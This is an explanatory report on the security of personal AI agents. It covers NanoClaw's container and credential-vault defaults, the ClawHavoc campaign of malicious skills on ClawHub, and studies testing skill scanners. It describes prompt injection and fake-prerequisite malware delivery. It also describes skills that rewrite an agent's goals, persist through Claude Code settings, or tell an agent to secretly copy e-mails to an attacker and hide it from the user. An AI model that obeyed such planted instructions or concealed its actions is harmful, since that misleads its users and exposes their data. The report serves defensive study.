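Handling files for the agent also exposes the host to attack. If the colleague attaches a PDF, the host writes it to a folder that the agent controls. A compromised agent could replace that folder with a symbolic link, which points to another place on the disk, and the host would then write the file there with its own permissions. NanoClaw's host therefore checks for such links before it writes. An error in that check could let an agent affect files outside the container even if Docker had no flaws, so this is the kind of code that Cohen wants people to be able to read.

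### Which protections are on

NanoClaw's hardening guide and its pages on credentials and self-modification, all from October 2026, give these defaults:

| Protection | On a new installation |
|---|---|
| A separate container for each session, without administrator rights | Always on |
| Keeping the agent's API keys in the vault | Always on |
| Approval before an agent permanently adds a package or MCP server | Always on |
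| Blocking other folders on the user's disk | On until the user writes an allowlist; permitted folders are read-only unless the user also allows writing |
| Screening of unknown senders | Depends on the chat app: most ask an administrator, while Signal and iMessage ignore strangers |
| Approval each time an agent uses a key | Off |
| Forcing all network traffic through the vault's gateway | Off |
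| Limits on processor use and memory | Off |

Unrestricted network access is the most important default. The proxy handles only programs that use the proxy setting, and a compromised agent can run one that doesn't. On a new installation, an agent following an injected instruction therefore cannot steal the keys, but it can send everything in the workspace to any address on the internet. The maintainers leave network access unrestricted because restricting it breaks tools that need a direct connection.

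Users may also expect a stronger boundary than they get. In March, Docker (2026) announced an integration that ran each NanoClaw agent in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The October guide describes the ordinary Docker container as the boundary and rules out a micro-VM. On a Linux machine, a container shares the host's kernel, and researchers occasionally find flaws that let a program escape. Cohen went too far in writing that an agent can't escape, whatever the configuration.

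### Add-ons inside the container and add-ons on the host

The container confines some of NanoClaw's add-ons but not others. MCP servers and software packages that an agent requests run inside it. Container skills, which teach the agent tasks such as browsing the web, also run there. A hostile local MCP server could read the workspace and use the accounts the user has granted that agent, but it could not read the rest of the disk. By contrast, Bolin noted that Codex's sandbox does not cover MCP servers.

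An agent that wants a new package or server must send a request, which an administrator approves or rejects on a card in a chat app. According to NanoClaw's *Self modification*, a package request contains names but no versions, so approving it installs whatever release is current. An agent can also install an npm package in its workspace for one session without asking. The approval requirement prevents an agent from making lasting changes to the container on its own, but it doesn't stop a compromised agent from downloading and running new code.

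Support for a chat app, by contrast, changes the host program. The user opens a coding agent such as Claude Code in their own copy of NanoClaw's source and invokes a skill, for example the one that adds Telegram. The coding agent follows the skill's written instructions:

1. It fetches the Telegram code from a branch of the project's repository and copies the files into place.
2. It adds one line to an existing file so that the host loads the new code at startup.
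3. It installs the library that the code needs, at an exact version.
4. It rebuilds the program and runs a test that checks whether Telegram has registered.

The new code then runs in the host process, outside every container, and receives every incoming Telegram message. No container would limit it if it were malicious. The test confirms that the code has loaded but doesn't check whether it is safe.

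Installations therefore differ. Someone who uses only Signal has no WhatsApp code, so a flaw in that code cannot hurt them. Cohen told Software Engineering Daily that he merges a function into the core only if he thinks 80 to 90% of users need it. Contributors submit other functions as skills to the maintainers, who review them. Open catalogues like ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, lack this review, and attackers have published malicious skills there. The drawback of varied installations is that fewer people run any particular combination of code, so fewer are likely to notice when two parts interact badly.

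Users can also ask the agent to change the code that runs it inside the container, and it passes these jobs to a separate "builder" agent. Tessl's *Self customize* reproduces the builder's instructions, which include rejecting any task that needs more than 200 new or 150 modified lines. Changes within those limits are short enough for a person to read, but the limits are only instructions, which the model may not follow.

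### "Don't trust AI agents", applied to NanoClaw

One programmer who had installed NanoClaw found the title of Cohen's essay ironic in a Hacker News discussion at the end of February. Extensions such as Discord support came as written instructions that an AI agent turned into code, so every installation contained custom code. The programmer added that nothing prevented the agent from modifying the core as well.

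Cohen replied that NanoClaw was a foundation for people to build their own versions on rather than run unchanged. He wrote that after the coding agent added Discord, users should review the changes rather than trust it to have left the security model intact. He thought this was realistic because the program would still have only 2,000 to 3,000 lines. He also said that skills had by then become tested reference implementations. The coding agent merged them with Git and had to improvise only where the new code conflicted with the user's own changes.

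The critic was right about the coding agent. It works on the host, outside the containers that confine the assistant, and it edits the program that builds those containers. The assistant, by contrast, has no access to the host's code. Cohen's reply is consistent with his essay, but it makes the user responsible for reviewing every change to the core. Ronacher's agent-written extensions for Pi leave their user with the same job. According to NanoClaw's website, users don't need to know how to code because a coding agent can apply later changes, but people who can't read code can't do the review that Cohen asks for.

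The project has since left less to the coding agent. NanoClaw's *Creating skills* describes the older model, in which adding a feature meant merging a branch into the user's copy. Cohen acknowledged in his interview that people whose copies had diverged from the original had trouble updating them. By October, NanoClaw's page on skills described the copying procedure above and ruled out merges. A user who adds Telegram now has to check a few copied files, which can be compared with the originals, and one new line.

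Users who write their own changes get less help. The maintainers ask them to turn each change into a skill with tests that fail if an update breaks it. The maintainers offer no such protection for edits made directly to the core.

### From 500 lines to 29,300

Published counts of NanoClaw's code differ by a factor of almost 60, partly because the code has grown and partly because people counted different things. The last column below assumes that a careful reviewer covers 200 to 400 lines an hour, a rule of thumb for code inspection.

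| Source and date | Lines | What the count covers | Stated time | Time at 200–400 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat, February 2026 | About 500 | "Core logic" | 8 minutes | 1.3 to 2.5 hours |
| Cohen, February 2026 | About 3,000 | The entire codebase | An afternoon | 7.5 to 15 hours |
| NanoClaw's website, October 2026 | About 29,300 | "Runtime TypeScript", 200 files | An afternoon | 73 to 147 hours |
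| The same website, for OpenClaw | 434,453 | "Runtime TypeScript", 3,680 files | 1–2 weeks | 1,086 to 2,172 hours |

The 500 lines were only the central part of a program that Cohen put at 3,000 lines the same month. His figure is the better baseline, and it implies roughly tenfold growth in eight months. That may be an underestimate, because the maintainers have since moved the WhatsApp code out of the core, and "runtime" suggests that the newer count leaves out tests. OpenClaw grew by less than a tenth from the 400,000 lines Cohen gave in February. It was then more than 130 times the size of NanoClaw and is now about 15 times as large.

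Some of the new code is probably for security. Cohen's February essay describes containers and a list of permitted folders, but no credential vault or approval cards. Protections like these, and like Pi's project trust, add code to the core.

All the counts appear to leave out third-party software that NanoClaw relies on. One example is the Agent SDK, but it runs inside the container, which limits the harm it could do. The vault runs outside the container and holds every key. According to NanoClaw's announcement, its maintainers replaced their own credential proxy with OneCLI's product. This moved the credential code out of the core, but users still have to trust it.

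The website still promises, as it did in February, that a developer can understand how the parts fit together in an "afternoon", although the program has changed since then. An afternoon may be enough for that, but reading all 29,300 lines in four hours would mean reading two lines a second. The line-by-line inspection that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended would take two to four working weeks. A company could spend that long on an assistant with access to its sales data. Few individuals would, and those who did would then have to keep up with the updates.

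### Letting a model do the reading

A current model can read the whole core in minutes, and VentureBeat's eight-minute estimate allowed for "a secondary AI" as the reader. The maintainers also use AI to review changes. Cohen told Software Engineering Daily that one agent checks each proposed change for security and code quality and writes a test plan. A testing agent then runs the changed program in a virtual machine, sends it messages through Telegram and reads the logs. The maintainers look at the results, may run their own tests, and decide whether to merge. Cohen called the review "somewhat useful" for catching edge cases, but thought agents were not very good at judging whether a change suits the project.

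Having a model review the code could replace weeks of reading with perhaps a day spent checking what the model found. It also makes a small core less of an advantage, because a model can read OpenClaw's code too, at about 15 times the cost. The user still has to decide how far to trust a report that lists no problems. The code may contain comments written to influence the reviewing model, so that model should not have permission to change files or access the user's accounts.

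A small core still helps the person who has to judge the findings. It would be sensible for a model to examine everything and for the user to read the parts of the host that start containers, check folders and handle approvals. These parts are much shorter than 29,300 lines, and an error in them matters more than one in the code that formats a message.

There is some evidence that removing features makes an agent harder to attack. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) reports tests of OpenClaw and two related platforms, though not NanoClaw, with five models. The researchers planted marked credentials and tracked whether they leaked through any of nine output channels. With GPT-5.4, attacks succeeded 70% of the time before hardening and 22% on SeClaw, a streamlined OpenClaw with extra defences. Part of the improvement came from removing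 features such as a loader for plugins that arrive inside skills. With Claude Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded about 22% of the time on every platform, and the hardening made almost no difference. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as removing features. The tests do not show whether a codebase is safer when people can read it.

### What the container cannot prevent

NanoClaw's maintainers assume that prompt injection will eventually succeed. They say a compromised agent could still post an attacker's text in any chat it serves, read or destroy its workspace, use every account the user has granted it access to, and affect later sessions by writing instructions into its own memory.

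In the late-payment example, the customer's reply might contain a hidden instruction to forward the sales records. An agent with permission to send e-mail could obey it, and the vault would supply the real Gmail token. The records would be sent even though the container was working as designed.

Some critics therefore thought that NanoClaw addressed the wrong problem. In *NanoClaw solves one of OpenClaw's biggest security issues*, a Hacker News thread that marsh_mellow started in February, the commenter senko argued that file access was not among OpenClaw's biggest problems, since a separate computer would solve it. In senko's view, the danger came from giving an assistant the user's data and the ability to act, both of which it needs to be useful. Senko is largely right but undervalues the vault, because running OpenClaw on a separate computer would still leave its keys where the agent could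 copy them.

The maintainers applied the same standard when security researchers reported that they could run commands in a NanoClaw container and send data out. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reproduces their reply of 23 May 2026, in which they said this was not a vulnerability because they already assume in their threat model that whoever controls an agent can take all the data it can reach. Pi's maintainers take a similar position, but NanoClaw at least has a container boundary, so a researcher could report an escape from it as a vulnerability. The boundary does less to protect other people on the internet, because an attacker can send spam or attack websites from inside the container as long as its network is open.

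To limit misuse of granted access, NanoClaw provides controls at the vault, most of which the user has to configure. An owner can let an agent read e-mail freely but require approval before it sends or deletes any. The vault then holds the request while an administrator reviews an approval card, and refuses it if nobody answers. This brings back permission prompts, which depend on the administrator recognising a bad request. It is still an improvement on prompts inside a harness, because the agent cannot use the key without going through the vault.

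Each agent group also has its own identity in the vault, and new agents start with no access to any key. OneCLI's *NanoClaw Now Uses Agent Vault as Its Default Credential Layer* gives the example of a limit of three Gmail requests an hour, so that a misbehaving agent deletes three e-mails instead of the whole inbox. But Gmail also accepts requests that delete many messages at once, so three requests could delete more than three e-mails.

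The network restriction blocks direct connections out of the container, so every request has to pass the vault's rules. It doesn't detect whether an e-mail to a permitted address contains sales records. For that, the maintainers rely on users to limit what each agent can access, a defence they call "yours, not the software's". They advise against putting an agent that talks to strangers in the same group as the user's code and the credentials for publishing it.

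Users also have to repair an agent's memory themselves. Cohen wrote in a February essay that nothing an agent did could persist after its container was destroyed, but the current threat model includes poisoned memory. Changes that an administrator approved appear in the agent's configuration, where the user can review and undo them, but changes to memory and standing instructions leave no such record. The user has to read those files to find an injected instruction and needs their own backup to restore an earlier version.

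## ClawHub and the campaign of malicious skills

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on its user's computer, takes requests through chat apps and can run shell commands, change files and use the network. It launched in November 2025, according to TechSpot, and had been called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became famous in late January 2026. Users extend it with skills. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, reported on 2 February that most users found and installed these through ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. By then attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills.

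### A small agent inside a large one

Ronacher wrote on 31 January that OpenClaw ran on "a little coding agent called Pi". According to OpenClaw's *Pi integration architecture*, its developers imported Pi's packages, created Pi's agent session inside their own code and gave it extra tools, rather than running Pi as a separate program. With the messaging gateway and everything else around Pi, OpenClaw reached the 400,000 lines that Cohen counted in February.

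OpenClaw has since stopped presenting Pi as its engine. In *Agent runtimes*, part of the documentation shipped with a May 2026 release, OpenClaw still called the built-in loop "OpenClaw PI embedded". In a later version of that page, OpenClaw calls it "OpenClaw embedded". According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime architecture*, the project now owns the runtime, and "pi" is only an old alias for it. Sessions still load extensions, skills, prompt templates and themes, the same four things a Pi package can contain, so the developers probably adapted Pi's code instead of starting again. The rest of OpenClaw has kept growing, and version 2.0, released at the end of August, combined more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 933 contributors.

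Pi's small core was still in place during the attack, but it made no difference because the attackers didn't need a bug in it. They needed only its ordinary tools for reading files and running commands. The same skills would have been just as dangerous in Pi on its own.

Almost anyone could publish on ClawHub. The only restriction the Chinese security company Antiy found was that publishers needed a GitHub account at least one week old.

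### From the first upload to the clean-up

Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates the first malicious skill to 27 January 2026. It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a prediction market. A few more appeared over the next two days. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu.

Oren Yomtov of the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the OpenClaw agent he was using for research. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), which the agent narrates, reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. Yomtov validated every finding. Koi published the results on 1 February and named the campaign ClawHavoc.

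Outsiders found the campaign, but Koi may not have been the first of them. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) appeared at about the same time, and its authors updated it on 2 and 3 February as the number of skills rose. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) credits OpenSourceMalware with documenting the first coordinated campaign of this kind, whereas Antiy credits Koi.

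The attackers disguised their skills as tools that would attract people with something to steal. Koi counted 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social-media tools and 34 Polymarket bots. Another 29 had names such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's command-line program, and 28 were disguised as software updaters.

On Macs, the usual payload was Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent out on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys, Telegram sessions, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Antiy found that it also shows a fake dialog to capture the user's system password. Windows users got a trojan that could record their keystrokes.

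Koi sent ClawHub the full list, and on 3 February an advisory on GitHub said that the skills had been taken down by hand. But on 5 February Antiy could still reach 60 malicious skills from one account, which had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found eight confirmed malicious skills still available that day, including three of the first four that Antiy had dated to January.

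There seems to be no published count of victims. Download counts are a poor substitute, because publishers can inflate them and a download does not mean anyone followed the instructions.

### A helper program that is the malware

Most of the campaign's skills worked through a fake prerequisite, in roughly these steps:

1. The user finds a skill that does what they want. Its documentation looks professional and may run to 500 or 700 lines, which Antiy suspects a model wrote.
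2. A section headed "Prerequisites" or "Setup" claims that the skill needs a separate helper program.
3. A Windows user gets a link to an archive that opens with a password. The password keeps scanners from looking inside. A Mac user gets a command to paste into the terminal, which downloads a script from elsewhere.
4. The user, or the agent on the user's behalf, installs the supposed helper, which runs with the user's rights and starts collecting data.

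The malware is therefore outside the skill's folder. A reviewer who reads the whole folder sees a request to install something, which many legitimate skills also contain. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, putting the script on a text-sharing site also let attackers change the payload without editing the published skill. A user who approved one version of the skill would have known little about what the command would download a week later.

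A container like NanoClaw's would confine a helper that the agent installed, but not a command that the user pasted into their own terminal.

Koi listed six skills separately from the main campaign, and they show what else a reviewer would have to look for. Two of them did search Polymarket, but about 180 lines into the code, a single command gave the attacker control of the machine each time the user ran a search. A supposed weather tool sent OpenClaw's file of access keys to an outside address. The remaining three required a fake login tool. Their Mac version downloaded its payload from the same server as the main campaign, and their names match those of the earliest skills Antiy lists, so the same people may well have tried out the method on a handful of skills before uploading hundreds.

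### Why the counts range from 76 to 1,184

| Source and date | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 | The 2,857 skills in the catalogue at the time of the audit |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 5 February | 76 | Skills confirmed by hand, out of 3,984 scanned |
| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 | Packages from ClawHub's whole history, including removed ones |
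| Koi, 16 February | 824 | A catalogue that had grown to more than 10,700 skills |

Antiy's figure is the highest mainly because it includes skills that ClawHub had already deleted. It may also count several versions of the same skill. Twelve accounts published all 1,184 packages, and two of those accounts published 1,067. Koi's second figure is higher than its first because the catalogue had grown and the campaign had continued with new disguises, including security scanners.

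The lowest figure for malicious skills comes from the strictest method. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at the security company Snyk scanned a historical copy of ClawHub with a tool that combines fixed rules with language models. The scanner reported a critical problem in 534 skills. The researchers then read flagged skills themselves and confirmed 76 as malicious, but did not have time to read them all.

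The count of 76 malicious skills is incomplete. It includes each skill once, however many versions it had, but treats copies republished under another name or account as separate skills. One publisher had used a program to produce more than 40 skills on the same pattern, so the 76 were not all developed independently.

The researchers also report that their critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100% of the confirmed skills and flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on another registry, skills.sh. The 90 to 100% figure means little, because the researchers found the 76 confirmed skills by checking what the scanner flagged, so any malicious skill it missed could not be among them.

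### 703 skills recovered from the wild

A fairer test needs malicious skills that researchers collected without relying on the scanners under test. These are hard to get, because registries delete them. For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) searched ClawHub and its mirrors for skills named in public reports and for others by the same accounts, and recovered deleted ones from version histories. Two security researchers read every candidate. This produced 703 malicious skills from 50 accounts.

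Of the 703 skills, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 569 (81%). A single account published 78% of the 247 skills in one cryptocurrency-theft campaign. The collection therefore shows what a few busy attackers did in early 2026. It probably also exaggerates their share of the attacks, because Guo and colleagues started from published reports, most of which were about large campaigns, and then followed the same accounts. They would have missed an attacker who published one careful skill that no report covered.

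Guo and colleagues describe prompt injection as nearly absent from the collection, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found it in 91% of their confirmed skills. The difference is largely due to how they classify attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, which would cover many fake prerequisites. Guo and colleagues mostly classify these as malware delivery, although they also use one to illustrate how prompt injection works.

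Twelve of the 703 attacked the agent itself, for example by rewriting its goals, identity or rules. One changed Claude Code's settings so that every new session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill's folder would not have undone the change.

### Misses and false alarms

To test scanners on more than one style of attack, Guo and colleagues had a language model write further malicious skills and ran each one with a coding agent in a sandbox. They kept the 3,214 that passed their check for malicious behaviour and added 27 from the scanners' own test suites, for 3,944 in total. For harmless examples they took 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills. They tested ten scanners, two of them both with and without a language model, which makes twelve configurations:

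| Scanner | Malicious skills missed, of 3,944 | False alarms, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 64 (1.6%) | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 287 (7.3%) | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 527 (13.4%) | 620 (15.5%) |
| SkillScan-Security | 631 (16.0%) | 2,542 (63.6%) |
| LLM Guard | 2,185 (55.4%) | 1,215 (30.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 2,541 (64.4%) | 384 (9.6%) |
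| Snyk Agent Scan | 2,814 (71.3%) | 82 (2.1%) |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | 2,814 (71.3%) | 548 (13.7%) |
| VirusTotal | 3,093 (78.4%) | 4 (0.1%) |
| Panguard Skill Auditor, rules only | 3,211 (81.4%) | 229 (5.7%) |
| SkillScan | 3,374 (85.5%) | 244 (6.1%) |
| Skill Security Scan | 3,602 (91.3%) | 858 (21.5%) |

Scanners that use a language model to compare a skill's instructions with its code miss the fewest malicious skills, but they also flag many harmless ones. A skill that installs a helper and requires an access token may be malicious or may need both to work, so the scanner has to assess whether the advertised task justifies them.

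VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real skills, but only 21.6% of the full set. It recognised nearly all the real skills that delivered known malware but only three of the 33 that stole credentials in other ways. Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 98.2% of the real skills. VirusTotal therefore finds repeats of ClawHavoc well, which would have helped ClawHub in February, but misses most other attacks. The real skills are biased towards known malware, and the full set towards methods that few attackers have used, since a model wrote four-fifths of it.

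VirusTotal's four false alarms also make it look more accurate than it is. The harmless skills had passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so ClawHub had already filtered out skills that VirusTotal flagged.

False alarms become the larger problem when malicious skills are rare. ClawHub had 67,453 skills at the end of May. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the registry's automated review judged 206 of them malicious. If that number were right and Sentry's scanner did as well on the whole catalogue as in the test, the scanner would catch about 203 malicious skills and flag roughly 15,750 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in 80 would be real. A registry could not block everything the scanner flagged, and users who ran it themselves would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

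### What ClawHub changed

ClawHub's first new rule was to hide any skill that three different people had reported, using a button added by Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder. Each user can have up to 20 reports open. This system is quick and takes little effort to run, but it works only after someone notices a problem, and an attacker with three accounts could presumably hide a competitor's legitimate skill.

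On 7 February OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every published skill. VirusTotal looks the files up in its database of known malware, and a Google model reads the skill and summarises what it does. ClawHub approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan every day in case a skill that looked clean turns out to be malicious. Steinberger and his co-authors wrote that this was "not a silver bullet", because an instruction in plain language matches no virus signature.

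ClawHub then added ClawScan, a review by a language model. According to OpenClaw, by 1 June every new version had to go through this review before publication. In ClawScan, an OpenAI Codex agent receives the results of VirusTotal, ClawHub's own code rules and SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that looks for hidden instructions and excessive permissions. The agent also considers the publisher's history and returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings alone do not block a skill. Koc and colleagues describe cryptographic signing of skills as proposed but not yet in place.

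ClawHub publishes the results. Each skill has an audit page and a "Skill Card" that lists its publisher, origin and abilities. ClawHub's *Lean Claude Code Harness*, for instance, audits a skill that gives advice on building a small, auditable harness. It describes the skill as containing only instructions and requesting no credentials, but still advises the user to restrict what the agent can access. The VirusTotal result was still pending, so a page without warnings does not always mean every check has finished.

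Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, also released the scan results for the whole catalogue. The three scanners seldom agreed. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the catalogue but only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawScan classified as malicious, while VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206. These two counts are not a fair comparison of the scanners, because ClawScan receives VirusTotal's results before classifying a skill, and SkillSpector checks for risky permissions more than for malware.

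### Evidence that the screening works

Unit 42 reports that ClawHub has removed the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. The share of malicious skills also looks much lower, at 206 of 67,453 in May compared with Koi's 341 of 2,857 in February. But the two figures come from different methods, and the later one is ClawHub's assessment of its own catalogue, which counts any malicious skill that ClawScan passes as clean. The drop could also be partly due to a few very active attackers losing their accounts.

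Unit 42's own search between February and May turned up five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

- Two posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for financial charts, and delivered password-stealing software to Macs. Their publisher uploaded them on 17 May with the same fake prerequisite that had appeared in more than 300 ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub passed one and had no verdict on the other.
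- One hid the start of a ClawHavoc-style attack in a README file padded with 22 megabytes of filler, which made it too large for many scanners to process. VirusTotal called it clean. The software company JFrog had described this skill publicly in March, and users could still download it in mid-May.
- One gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission.
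- One had agents pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to push up the price of a new token.

After Unit 42 reported them, ClawHub deleted all five and banned the accounts.

Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its five cases can't show how many others got through. They do show that ClawHub could still miss the best-known attack in its history three months later. All five date from before the Nvidia scanner was added to the process, but it might not have helped much, since it flagged few of the malicious skills in Koc and colleagues' data. ClawScan's language model is a better reason to hope for improvement, since such models did well on fake prerequisites in Guo and colleagues' test. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of ClawHub's screening since June.

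### What users still have to do

Review has moved further from users to the registry than any other task. In January, users who didn't read a skill could not count on anyone else having read it. ClawHub now pays for a model to examine every version, but it leaves the difficult cases to users. In May, 25,504 skills, or 38% of the catalogue, were marked "suspicious", and users can still install such skills after seeing a warning. Because so many skills carry the warning, it doesn't help users much in choosing between them.

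ClawHub now also does part of the work of checking updates, by scanning new versions and rescanning old ones. But it cannot scan material that a skill downloads each time the skill runs. The publisher of the financial-advice skill could change the recommended products at any time by editing a file on their own server.

ClawHub still leaves it to users to restrict what skills can do. A skill with a clean verdict acts with whatever authority the user has given the agent, and in June Unit 42 still described ClawHub's skills as having broad access to the local system. Users who want to limit that access have to set up a sandbox.

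The registry and outside security companies now both look for malicious skills. The outside companies found the original campaign and the five skills that got past the screening. Users have to do most of the repair themselves. ClawHub can delete a skill from its catalogue and ban the publisher, but malware that a user has already installed stays on the machine. Unit 42 found that some of the fake updaters had scheduled a task that kept contacting the attacker even after the user removed the skill. Antiy advises users to check their recent downloads, delete malicious skills and replace every password and token connected to OpenClaw.

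To do that, people first have to learn that they installed something malicious. According to *Openclaw*, ClawHub's audit of a skill that connects agents to the registry, ClawHub may receive a minimal record when a logged-in user installs a skill, unless the user turns this off. ClawHub could use these records to warn some of the people affected.

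## How common malicious and vulnerable skills are

ClawHavoc showed that attackers can fill a registry with malicious skills within days, but it is weak evidence of how likely a user is to install one at other times or from other marketplaces. Researchers' estimates of the share of skills that are malicious or vulnerable range from 0.16% to 26%, mostly because they counted different things.

A malicious skill is one designed to harm the user, such as a calculator that secretly gives its author control of the machine. A vulnerable skill has an honest author who made a mistake that an attacker can exploit. An over-privileged skill is one that can do more than its job requires, such as a text formatter with access to the user's passwords. It may contain no bugs, but its extra access lets an attacker who injects instructions do more harm.

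Three studies give different weight to malicious and vulnerable skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched skills for risky patterns. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran suspicious skills to see which did harm. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured what skills can do, separately from what their authors intend.

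| Study | Skills examined | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132, from December 2025 | Any of 14 risky patterns | 26.1% |
| | | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380, from January 2026 | Malicious behaviour that two reviewers confirmed | 0.16% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309, from July and August 2026 | A scanner verdict of "malicious" or "suspicious" | 5.4% |
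| | | Significant exposure, whatever the author's intent | 49% |
| | | At least one powerful ability, such as running shell commands | 70% |

### Risky patterns in a quarter of skills

Two months after Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code, Liu, Wang and colleagues crawled 42,447 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both marketplaces listed skills from public GitHub repositories without requiring a security review. The researchers removed duplicates, non-English skills, skills with fewer than ten lines of instructions, and 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, which left 31,132.

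Search rules and text classifiers flagged 12,847 candidates, and a Claude model then checked whether each one matched any of the 14 patterns. Each pattern has a fixed severity. Failing to pin a dependency's version is low, using administrator rights without an explanation is medium, and collecting access keys or downloading and running an outside script is high. The model confirmed 8,126 skills. Of these, 1,619 had a high-severity pattern, and nearly half had only low-severity patterns.

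To check the method, two researchers read 200 skills, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each, without seeing the scanner's results. They judged 63 to be vulnerable. The scanner had caught 52 of those and wrongly flagged eight others. That is a respectable result, but it only measures how well the scanner detects whether a skill has any risky pattern. The researchers give no separate accuracy figure for the high-severity group.

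Their follow-up casts doubt on their claim that high-severity patterns strongly suggest malicious intent. They examined the 87 skills that looked most dangerous and found clear signs of malice in only 23. If the same share held for all 1,619 skills with high-severity patterns, about 430 would be malicious, or 1.4% of the sample. The true share is probably lower, because the 87 were the worst cases. Legitimate software can also match these patterns, since plenty of it installs itself by downloading and running a script.

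Security tools can also be flagged wrongly, because a skill for testing a company's defences has to look for passwords and sensitive files. The scanner flagged 67.4% of the skills in this category, but about two-thirds of the 60 flagged skills that the researchers read seemed to be legitimate tools. They advise readers to treat the 26.1% as skills that need review, not as confirmed malware.

### 157 skills that did harm

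The second study began with the same two marketplaces a month later. Skillsmp.com had grown from 15,082 listings to 73,193 in that time, so the sample was much larger. Liu, Chen and colleagues narrowed it down in three steps:

1. Search rules and a language model reduced the 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate several times in a container that held fake access keys, and recorded its files, commands and network traffic. 762 did something suspicious.
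3. Two researchers independently compared what each of the 762 did with what its description promised. They confirmed 157 as malicious.

Most of the other 605 were harmless programs with a security purpose, such as password managers.

The 632 "vulnerabilities" in the study are individual harmful techniques that the researchers labelled in the 157 malicious skills, about four in each, not 632 vulnerable skills. About 84% were in the SKILL.md file and only 8.5% in executable code, so a reviewer who read just the scripts would have missed most of them. One e-mail skill instructed the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of messages and not to mention it in the conversation.

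The researchers call 157 a lower bound. A malicious skill could delay its attack past the 60-second limit, or not attack if it detected the container. The researchers rechecked a tenth of the rejected candidates and found that 1.9% were missed attacks. That suggests about 80 more among all the candidates, which would raise the rate from 0.16% to 0.24%. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test. The researchers don't say how many of these would have done any harm, so the true number could be much higher. They also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern in the first step.

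The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. This is fairly weak evidence that the skills were malicious, because a marketplace has little reason to keep a skill after receiving a detailed malware report, but Liu, Chen and colleagues treat the removals as independent confirmation.

### Harmless skills with a lot of power

Pandey and colleagues took 3,947 listings from skillsmp.com and 2,362 from ClawHub, by a total of 2,392 publishers. They sampled by popularity, leaving out the most popular skills, which people already examine, and unused ones, which endanger nobody. They ran all but three of the listings in a sandbox, whether or not they looked suspicious. One model read each skill's files, and in most cases a second model judged the record of what the skill did when it ran.

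The scanner scored each listing for malicious intent and, separately, for exposure, meaning how much harm the skill's access could allow if something went wrong. It also listed each skill's abilities. It judged 206 listings malicious and 132 suspicious. Far more, 1,621, had high or critical exposure. Four in five of those showed no sign of bad intent, so a marketplace that looks only for malware would let them through.

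The scanner found that the agent's authority extended beyond the task in 776 listings, or 12%. This is a closer measure of over-privilege than the 70% figure, because a skill may need the access it has. One that deploys a website, for example, needs a shell. The 12% figure still depends on a model's opinion of what the task requires.

Authors can list the tools a skill uses at the top of its SKILL.md file, but the list doesn't restrict the skill. In Claude Code, it removes the permission prompts for those tools and leaves all the others available. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header had such a list, and 59% of the lists left out something the skill could do. 304 lists included tools the skill didn't seem to need, which would remove prompts for no benefit. The format also has no way to declare that a skill reads passwords or access keys.

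The researchers read 140 of the supposedly benign listings in full and found no threats. The scanner therefore probably missed threats in no more than 2.1% of all such listings, though that could still be about 125 listings. The researchers had not finished reviewing the flagged listings, so they give no false-alarm rate. That is a serious gap, because about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools. Whether a marketplace should carry such tools is a policy question, and a user who installs one may know what it is.

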